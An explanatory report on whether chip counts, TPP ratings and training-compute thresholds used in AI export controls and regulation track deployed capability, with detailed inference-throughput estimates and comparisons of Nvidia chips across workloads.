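# Do chip counts and training-compute thresholds track deployed AI capability? Measuring inference capacity as efficiency improves

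## What chip and FLOP limits count, and what they are meant to track

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. Governments restrict the export of advanced chips, cap the chip performance that certain customers may use, and place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Officials use chip and training-compute totals as proxies for what people can do with AI and on what scale, which is their main concern but is harder to measure. Better chips, software and models keep changing how much AI work a given total represents.

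### Training, inference and the units

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The model's input and output text is divided into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. Many AI companies charge by the token to cover the cost of inference.

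One training run takes far more computation than one answer, and running a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips. But a company trains a model once and may then use it to answer billions of requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects company estimates of the split between training and inference, which is the running of trained models. Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use to inference in 2019 to 2021, while Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 80 to 90 percent of the work. Those figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a rough guide at best.

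A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Over a week, that adds up to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP done by every chip over the whole training run. A developer would need about 53,000 A100s for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more in practice because chips rarely run at their peak speed.

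US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,992. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. Nvidia's H100, for instance, does about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800 in both formats. Analysts also convert stocks of mixed chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak FLOP/s. A thousand A100s equal about 315 H100s by this measure.

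These ratings all come from specification sheets. Epoch AI, a research group that uses TPP to compare chips, warns that a chip's performance on a real workload can differ substantially from its rating, because performance also depends on the software, the model, the memory and the network between chips.

The limits are supposed to track deployed capability, meaning which tasks an actor's AI systems can do and how many they can do per day. A laboratory running one copy of an outstanding model can do many kinds of tasks but can complete only a few per day.

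### Limits on hardware, thresholds on training

US export controls are the main example of a limit on hardware. The 2022 version restricted chips by their processing power combined with the speed of the links between them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS, sums up the assumption behind the controls as "performance = quality × quantity". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) uses per-chip thresholds. Officials now review exports to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, and its inclusion suggests that TPP alone is an incomplete measure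 of a chip.

Other limits apply to a whole stock of chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2026 to supply a data centre that they know will provide a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

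Thresholds on training compute apply to models. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

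That order also set a hardware limit, requiring reports on computing clusters rated above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that rating, running at its peak, would reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Sastry and colleagues point out that a regulator who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could train a model of a given size. Those specifications give only a rough idea of what the cluster could do with a model that someone else had already trained.

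### Why regulators chose compute

A government that wants to steer AI could try to control the data, the algorithms, the researchers or the finished models. Data, algorithms and models are files or ideas, so anyone with a copy can make another. Researchers are hard to quantify, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four properties that follow from this.

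Large installations are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the facility needs permits, power lines and a very large building. Chips are also excludable, because their holder can refuse to let others use them, and two customers cannot use the same processing time. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Very few companies make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

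All of this makes compute practical to govern, but that matters only if compute is related to capability. The evidence for that link comes mostly from training. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between the computation used to train a model and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better have tended to have wider abilities. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, that a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets, and that the measure spares small firms because only expensive projects reach the threshold. They concede that direct tests of a model's capabilities would be a better guide to risk. But such tests are harder to carry out and can't be run until there is a model to test, so they recommend the threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer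 examination.

The link is looser for inference. Sastry and colleagues expect wider deployment, which takes more chips, to have more impact, but they note that some uses matter far more than others and that developers can often compress a large model until it runs on modest hardware. They still think compute can help show which actors have the largest inference capacity. This claim is more limited than the one they make for training, and a chip limit depends on it if the limit is meant to restrain the use of AI as well as its development.

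Training compute can be quantified, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking the totals that developers report.

### From chips to completed tasks

The volume part of deployed capability can be written as a short formula:

tasks per second = number of chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per task

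It holds only for tasks the model can do. If the model cannot do a task, the answer is zero, however many chips there are.

The number of chips here means chips running inference, so those used for training or sitting idle must be subtracted from any total stock. Tokens per second per chip depends on the chip, the model, the software that runs it, the length of the requests and how quickly each user expects a reply. Tokens per task covers everything the system reads and writes before it has a finished result, including intermediate reasoning and failed attempts.

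Some invented round numbers show how much the last two factors matter.

| Case | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per task | Tasks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Faster software | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Faster software and a more economical model | 10,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| The same software on much harder tasks | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 5 |
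| A rival with more chips and older methods | 40,000 | 500 | 200,000 | 100 |

An inspector counting chips would record 10,000 in each of the first four cases, although output ranges from 5 to 2,500 tasks per second. The rival in the last row has four times as many chips as the actor in the first row but the same output.

The number of chips still matters. If the other two factors stay fixed, halving the chips halves the output, and chips, unlike models and software, can't be downloaded. When all the actors in a comparison run similar models on similar software, ranking them by chip count gives the same order as ranking them by output. How far chip counts can be trusted therefore depends on how much the other two factors vary between actors and from year to year, which has to be measured.

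The formula also shows where each kind of rule applies. A hardware limit applies to the number of chips, and a rating such as TPP partly covers the second factor, since it reflects a chip's peak speed. A training threshold concerns the condition attached to the formula, which is the range of tasks a model can do at all. Neither kind of rule covers tokens per task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the training thresholds of the EU and the revoked US order with the UK's non-statutory code and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

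### Three ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they can't measure the one they care about. Its mildest failure is when the same reading comes to represent more capability than it used to. If every actor moves from the first row of the table to the third, 10,000 chips do 25 times the work, but an actor with 20,000 is still ahead of one with 10,000. A regulator can correct for this by changing the limit. Epoch AI, in an essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, accepts that periodic updates could be enough if better pre-training methods were the only thing changing. (Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Even then, people could disagree about whether to raise or lower the limit. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, but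 that there would be reason to raise it if evidence showed that models just above it pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brought a growing number of small firms within its scope.

Moving the limit does not help when an actor with a lower reading can do more than one with a higher reading. The rival in the table has 40,000 chips but falls far behind an actor that runs 10,000 on better software. Training totals have the same weakness. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. The newer model, o1, had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and spent longer on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed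 the score. OpenAI has not published the underlying figures, and Epoch AI presumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o. If the estimate is even roughly right, two developers can report nearly the same training total and have models of very different ability.

The third failure is deliberate evasion: once a number has legal consequences, people look for ways to keep it down while keeping capability up. A chip designer who faces a limit on TPP alone can cut the chip's peak arithmetic without slowing its memory. For training thresholds, Ansari repeats four routes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or spend an unusually large amount of computation at inference. Ansari suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that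 answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length.

Heim and Koessler argued in May 2024 that training compute is fairly hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker and less risky model. That argument is weaker now that o1 has made long reasoning at inference a standard way to increase capability, but it still partly holds. Increasing capability at inference takes more tokens per task, which the formula counts. A developer who stays under a training threshold by making a hundred attempts at every problem needs about a hundred times as many chips to finish the same number of tasks, so a limit on chips restricts developers who avoid the training threshold this way more than it restricts others.

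How much these failures matter depends on what the rule is for. A filter that selects a dozen developers for closer inspection can still work after considerable drift, provided the developers worth inspecting stay above it. But any drift undermines a cap meant to hold a country's deployed capability below some fixed amount. If each chip comes to do 25 times the work, an unchanged cap becomes 25 times looser.

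## Estimating how many tokens a stock of chips can produce

No specification sheet lists how many tokens a chip produces per second, so an analyst has to measure the rate or calculate it from what the chip does while running a language model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates it for two recent Nvidia chips and shows every formula.

The article assumes that all of these chips run Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026 for anyone to download. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them to process each token. The main hardware is the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips connected by fast links so that they work almost as one large machine. Nvidia rates the rack at 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. It holds 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can move 576 terabytes per second between that memory and its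 arithmetic units.

Each request in the basic case has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, is a little shorter, with about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output.

### Reading the input and writing the reply

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole input at once. For each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it will need when processing later tokens, and stores them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to process the entire input again for every token it wrote.

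During decode, the model generates its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At each step, the chips read the model's parameters and the request's KV cache from memory, compute one token, and add the results to the cache.

During prefill, the chips fetch each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic throughput limits speed. During decode, they fetch the same parameters to produce a single token for each request. The arithmetic units are idle most of the time while data arrives, so memory bandwidth limits speed.

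Operators reduce the waste in decode by batching, or running many users' requests together. One pass through the parameters then yields a new token for every request in the batch. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per token, because every request has its own cache.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The real figure is somewhat higher because Moonshot keeps the attention layers and a few other parts at higher precision, according to a model overview from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. The cache holds 576 numbers for each token in each of the model's 61 layers. At one byte per number, that is about 35 kilobytes per token, or 281 megabytes for an 8,000-token input.

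### How long a batch takes

Epoch AI estimates the time for each stage with one rule:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

The rule drops the smaller of the two times. This is usually safe because one tends to be far larger than the other, and because a chip can load the parameters for the next layer while it computes the current one.

During prefill, each parameter in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so 32 billion parameters require 64 billion operations. At the rack's peak speed, these operations take 0.7 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens. Attention, the step that draws information from earlier tokens, adds about 0.2 milliseconds, bringing the total to roughly 1 millisecond per request. Fetching the parameters takes 500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second, or 0.87 milliseconds, and one fetch serves the whole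 batch. Writing the cache takes almost no time. For a batch of 100 requests, arithmetic therefore takes about 100 milliseconds and data movement less than 1.

In decode, the chips fetch the parameters again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds however many requests there are. Reading the cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request over the whole reply. Arithmetic adds 0.3 milliseconds per request, so it takes less time than data movement at any number of requests.

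Since each stage leaves idle what the other one needs, operators overlap them. With a technique called chunked prefill, the software cuts new inputs into pieces and processes them while other requests are waiting on memory. A batch of B requests then takes the larger of two totals, in milliseconds:

arithmetic = 1.0B + 0.3B = 1.3B

data movement = 869 + 0.5B

The batch produces 1,000 × B output tokens in that time. Without the overlap, a batch of 870 requests would take about 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3.

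| Requests at once | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 520 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1,131 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,090 | 1,417 | 1,414 | 769,000 | 710 |
| 2,000 | 2,600 | 1,869 | 769,000 | 380 |
| 5,000 | 6,500 | 3,369 | 769,000 | 150 |

Increasing the batch from 100 requests to 400 makes it take only 16 percent longer and produces almost three and a half times as many tokens per second. Beyond about 1,090 requests, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, so extra requests slow each user down without increasing the rack's output.

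Epoch AI puts this crossover near 870 requests. Its article calculates 0.3 milliseconds per request for decode arithmetic but uses 0.5 in a later sum. Using 0.5 lowers the crossover from 1,090 to 870 requests and the rack's ceiling from 769,000 to 667,000 tokens per second. The article's own total for the rack at peak specifications, which also accounts for speculative decoding (software that drafts several tokens ahead), is 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. These differences are small compared with the gap between any of the figures and what racks achieve in practice.

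### Fitting the estimate to measured speeds

The per-user speeds in the last column of the table are much higher than those of commercial services, which ran at roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second when Epoch AI spot-checked them. The formulas alone give an operator no reason to let a user's speed fall below about 700 tokens per second, because larger batches stop increasing total output at that point.

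Real chips fall short of their peak arithmetic speed, have to exchange data with one another, and take time to start each step of the computation. Epoch AI represents these slowdowns with three numbers: the shares of peak arithmetic speed and peak memory bandwidth that the chips achieve, and a fixed delay for every token. It chose the values that best matched 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with the same architecture, on Nvidia chips. For each run, it compared the predicted and measured waits for the first token and for each later one.

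The runs come from InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis operates. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the firm runs models on real hardware, publishes the exact settings, and links every result to its log so that outsiders can repeat the test.

The best fit was 65 percent of peak arithmetic, 30 percent of peak bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30 percent reflects both memory performance and traffic between chips, because the model has no separate term for that traffic.

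With these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for a GB200 rack falls from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. The simple formulas above give a similar result, with about 12,000 simultaneous requests and 420,000 tokens per second at the article's assumed minimum of 35 tokens per second per user. The corrections also raise the crossover from around a thousand requests to many thousands, because memory loses more of its rated speed than arithmetic does. Bandwidth therefore matters over a much wider range of batch sizes than the specification sheet suggests, but TPP measures only arithmetic.

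The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation and may be unreliable. Epoch AI says that the uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average, and that the fastest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

Measurements on the GB200 itself are much lower. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* (2026) reports 13,143 tokens per second per chip for the same input and output lengths, at 50 tokens per second per user. That figure includes input tokens, and only one token in nine is output, so a rack of 72 chips produces about 105,000 output tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* (2026), using results up to early August, lists 4,594 tokens per second per chip at the same speed per user, or about 37,000 output tokens per second per rack.

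Software may explain part of the spread between those two results, since the firm repeats its tests as new versions appear. Accounting may explain another part, because some setups use separate pools of chips for prefill and decode, and SemiAnalysis warns that certain per-chip figures for them divide output by the chips in only one pool. The faster reply speed explains little of the gap with the model, because raising the floor from 35 to 50 tokens per second lowers the calculated output by only about a sixth. So 400,000 is best treated as what a well-run full rack might reach, and the published measurements support between a tenth and a quarter of that.

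### Longer inputs

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the newer GB300. Epoch AI counts these as 48,000 racks and roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power in FLOP/s. It then estimates how many output tokens they could produce together for three input lengths. The totals appear alongside a single rack's share and a recomputation from the simple formulas with the three corrections.

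| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Average per rack | Recomputed for one GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 420,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 116,000 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The recomputation leaves out speculative decoding and the GB300's extra speed, so the match is partly luck. It does confirm the 40-fold fall in output from the same chips.

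Inputs in the last row are 16 times as long as those in the first, which explains only part of the fall. The rest comes from attention. The model passes 16 times as many tokens through its parameters, so that part of prefill grows from 0.7 to 11 milliseconds. But each token also attends to 16 times as much earlier text, on average, so the attention part grows 256-fold, from 0.2 to about 45 milliseconds.

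Long inputs also fill the memory. The cache for one 128,000-token request takes about 4.5 gigabytes, so a rack can hold fewer than 3,000 such requests at once, compared with more than 40,000 of the short ones.

The middle row is closest to ordinary use of AI for programming, where requests average around 25,000 input tokens. Long sessions by agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results, can run to several hundred thousand. The bottom row of the table fits these sessions poorly because Epoch AI assumes that all 128,000 tokens of every request still have to be read. An agent's request is mostly the history of its own session, and the operator can keep the KV cache for that history from one step to the next.

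Operators can reuse a very high share of input. SemiAnalysis built a test from recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports that the test's median input is 140,000 tokens and that the median share a perfect cache could supply is 99.2 percent. In its guide to running Kimi K2.6, Nvidia assumes 90 percent reuse for agents, with a median input of 64,000 tokens and replies of 400 tokens.

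A rack produces more tokens when requests reuse cached input. Suppose 99 percent of a 128,000-token input is already in the cache. By the same formulas, the arithmetic for the whole request takes about 4 milliseconds instead of 60. Reading the cache during decode takes about 8 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth replaces arithmetic as the limit. After the efficiency corrections, a rack produces roughly three times as many tokens as when every input is new. The half-billion figure is therefore probably too low for agents, provided the operator has somewhere to store the caches. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), when fast memory runs out, caches spill into the servers' ordinary memory and then onto disks, both of which are slower to read.

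The 40-fold fall is also specific to this model. According to SemiAnalysis, most attention layers in Kimi K3, Moonshot's next-generation model, keep a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the text. The work in those layers grows linearly with input length, not quadratically, so an estimate for K3 would still fall as inputs lengthen, but less steeply.

### Faster replies

Users also differ in how quickly they need tokens. Engineers use the term "interactivity" for the speed at which one user receives them, measured in tokens per second per user. At 50 tokens per second per user, a new token appears every 20 milliseconds.

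High interactivity, meaning many tokens per second for each user, requires small batches. These reduce a chip's total output because fewer requests share each pass through the parameters. Shan and colleagues compare large batches to a bus, which costs less per passenger but stops for everyone, and small batches to a race car. In one InferenceX setup, raising interactivity about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, cut each chip's output about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

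The measurements for Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks fall in the same way. They count input and output tokens together.

| Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each chip |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13,143 |
| 74 | 6,866 |
| 99 | 1,548 |
| 141 | 733 |

Raising the speed from 50 to 99 cuts output by nearly nine-tenths. Output drops by about half between 50 and 74, then by more than three-quarters of what remains between 74 and 99. An estimator with only a measurement at 50 therefore can't use simple proportion to estimate output at 100.

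At the fastest settings, even memory bandwidth is no longer a useful guide to speed. Shan and colleagues consider one user running a model called GLM-5 on a server with eight B200 chips. The model needs about 21 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and the server can move 64 terabytes per second, which suggests a speed of about 3,000 tokens per second. With 8,000 tokens of input, the best result they had recorded with conventional software was 181 tokens per second, even on a full rack of GB300s. Delays hold the chips back. Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and each takes time to start and finish. Memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but the wait before data begins to arrive has not improved.

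The speed a regulator should assume depends on the use that causes concern. Voice assistants and interactive programming need quick replies, but SemiAnalysis gives offline summarisation as a case where an operator can accept slow replies in exchange for far more output. A government that wanted to search millions of intercepted messages overnight could run its chips at the slow, high-output settings in the table. An estimate based on the speed of a commercial chat service would understate how many messages the government could search.

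### Errors in capacity estimates

The quickest way to estimate capacity is to divide a rack's peak speed by the operations each token needs. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, that is 720 quadrillion operations per second ÷ 64 billion operations per token, or about 11 million tokens per second. This is 28 times the corrected estimate of 400,000.

Most of that gap comes from the workload. The quick method counts every token the rack processes, and in the basic case eight out of nine are input, which accounts for a factor of nine. The remaining factor of about three comes from ignoring attention, memory and the difference between peak and real speed. Nvidia also lists a peak of 1,440 quadrillion operations per second, which applies only when the chip can skip certain zeros in the data. Using that figure by mistake would double the error.

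Nobody can check or compare a capacity figure that doesn't include the workload. "A rack produces 400,000 tokens per second" could be a fair estimate or a large exaggeration. A complete version would be "The rack produces 400,000 output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, with 8,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output per request, at no less than 35 tokens per second for each user." Changing any of those terms changes the figure, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. For this reason, SemiAnalysis publishes curves of output against speed rather than a single figure for the rack. When a company or government quotes a token total without these details, the first question to ask is whether it includes input.

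Estimators also tend to assume that every chip is in use. Producing 20 billion tokens per second would require all 3.4 million chips to serve Kimi K2.6 around the clock with full batches. In practice, some chips train models, some are waiting for installation or repair, and demand varies through the day. Epoch AI mentions that Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged use at other times, which suggests that at least one large operator is short of chips for part of the day and has spare chips at other times. In a hypothetical stock where half the chips were training models and the other half were busy serving them 60 percent of the time, output would be 30 percent of capacity.

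An estimate of what an actor's AI systems do on an ordinary day should exclude the chips used for training. But an operator could pause a training run and use its chips for inference, so a rule meant to limit what an actor could do in a crisis has to count the whole stock.

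## Converting different chips to a common unit

Most large operators own chips of several makes and generations, so adding up their computing power requires a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares chips by their peak arithmetic speed. It works better than counting chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the third quarter's shipments at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

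H100-equivalents measure only a chip's arithmetic speed, but during decode the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Two chips with equal FLOP/s can therefore generate tokens at very different rates.

### The H100 and the H200

Nvidia's H100 (2022) and H200 (2024) contain the same processor die, according to the think tank IFP, but the H100 has five stacks of memory and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. Their peak speeds are the same, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the H100, and 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200.

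Where bandwidth limits decode, the H200 should be about 43 percent faster than the H100 with the same batch. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, reports a larger speedup of up to 1.9 times on Llama 70B. Memory size probably explains the difference. At one byte per parameter, the model's 70 billion parameters fill 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes for KV caches on an H100 and 71 on an H200. The H200 can therefore hold far more requests at once, so each pass through the parameters yields more tokens. The gain should mostly disappear during prefill of long new inputs, where the limit is arithmetic speed, which is the same on both chips.

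Memory size can also decide whether a server can run a model. In Wing's example, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers. A server with eight H200s has enough memory, at 1,128 gigabytes, but one with eight H100s has only 640, so its operator has to use fewer bits per number or split the model between servers.

### Number formats and fast links

Newer chips can also do arithmetic on shorter numbers. The H100 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, and its highest rating is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 7.6 times as many. Its TPP is only 3.8 times as high, because TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one.

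The right ratio depends on the model. A model needs the same number of operations per token at any numerical precision, so if it answers equally well at 4 bits, 7.6 is the fairer ratio for arithmetic. If it needs 8 bits, the 4-bit rating is irrelevant.

The number of chips that work together also matters. Large models have to be spread over several chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* shows that fast links join H100s in groups of eight, at 450 gigabytes per second per chip. Traffic outside the group uses a network connection that carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second, a ninth of the speed. In GB200 and GB300 racks, fast links join 72 chips.

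A bigger group also uses a smaller share of its memory to store the model, since it needs only one copy. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, out of 640 in a group of eight H100s or 20,700 in a GB300 rack. The last column of the table shows how many KV caches for 128,000-token requests would fit in the remaining memory, calculated at 4.5 gigabytes each.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips per group | Long caches per chip |
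|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | 8 | 4 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | 8 | 17 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 186 | 8 | 72 | 40 |
| GB300 | 3.8 | 288 | 8 | 72 | 62 |

The H200 has room for more than four times as many long requests as the H100, although the two chips have the same TPP. The GB300 has room for 16 times as many as the H100, with only 3.8 times the TPP. These ratios compare memory capacity, not speed, and an operator can partly work around the H100's limit. Two H100 servers sharing one copy of the model would fit about 11 caches per chip instead of 4, but the slower network between the servers would have to carry traffic between the two halves of the model.

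### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which is meant to account for these differences by including memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch built the index because inference performance can improve much more from one chip to another than FLOP/s does (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

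Combining the index with chip sales data, Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared the growth of two totals. Capacity for agentic inference, meaning work by AI agents, grew 4.6 times in a year. Total 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Dividing one by the other gives the gain per unit of compute:

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8

At those rates, compute doubles in just under nine months and agentic capacity in about five and a half. Someone tracking only FLOP/s would have underestimated agentic capacity by nearly half after one year. Capacity grew faster than compute because of the kinds of chips companies bought, since the estimate combines a hardware comparison with sales records. Part of the difference may also come from 4-bit arithmetic, which a total of 8-bit compute leaves out.

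Six months earlier, in May 2026, Epoch AI had found no such gain. It estimated that compute was growing 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times, and that inference capacity was growing 3.4 times, the same as compute. The difference in method probably explains more of the discrepancy than the six months do. The May model assumed every chip was in a 72-chip rack, so it excluded any benefit from moving out of eight-chip servers. It also treated all input as new text, which makes arithmetic the limit over the long run. Bandwidth growing 4.1 times instead of 3.4 would explain a gain of only 1.2, so most of the 1.8 must come from something else, such as larger memories and larger groups of chips.

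The 1.8 figure therefore applies to agents, and it could be close to 1 for an operator whose chips mainly read fresh documents. The agentic figure is more relevant for a large commercial stock of chips because long agent sessions now dominate production traffic, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

### Why published ratios disagree

Individual chip models can differ by much more than the gain of 1.8 across the world's chips, because new hardware makes up only part of any total. Nvidia has published several comparisons of its recent chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) covers the company's claim that GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt when users need quick replies. Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026),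 an August post on Nvidia's blog, gave a ratio of up to 15 on AgentX, the SemiAnalysis test that replays recorded coding sessions.

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts how many coding agents a system can keep running while meeting set speed targets. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports that the GB300 supported 61,400 agents per megawatt and the H200 2,600, a ratio of about 24 rather than the 20 in the headline. Per chip, the GB300 supported 57.5 agents and the H200 1.4, a ratio of 41. At the low end, Tech Edition (2025) reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip also sold in eight-chip servers, produced four times as many tokens as the H200 on Llama 3.3 70B.

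| Newer chip | Older chip | Workload | Ratio | Measured per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | H200 | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | chip |
| GB300 | Hopper | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | up to 15 | megawatt |
| GB300 | H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AA-AgentPerf | 24 | megawatt |
| GB300 | H200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AA-AgentPerf | 41 | chip |
| GB300 | Hopper | Quick replies | up to 50 | megawatt |

These are all Nvidia's claims about Nvidia's products, though SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis designed the tests.

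Much of the spread comes from the workload. Llama 70B fits on one chip, so large groups and fast links add little, and the measured ratio of 4 is close to what arithmetic alone predicts (2.3 by TPP, 4.5 by raw operations). DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs about 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits. That is more than an H100 server holds, and it leaves about 40 gigabytes per chip for caches on an H200 server, compared with about 275 on a GB300 rack. Agents make the shortage worse because their inputs are long and mostly reused. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 GB300 vs H200* explains that replayed sessions test cache capacity and the movement of caches between machines as well as the chips, and that tests with fixed-length inputs compare the chips more cleanly.

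The required speed per user can change a ratio just as much. Suppose an old server can give a single user at most 60 tokens per second. It can serve one user at a required speed of 59 but none at 61, so its disadvantage against any faster machine grows without limit as the requirement rises. An "up to" figure usually comes from a required speed near the old server's limit.

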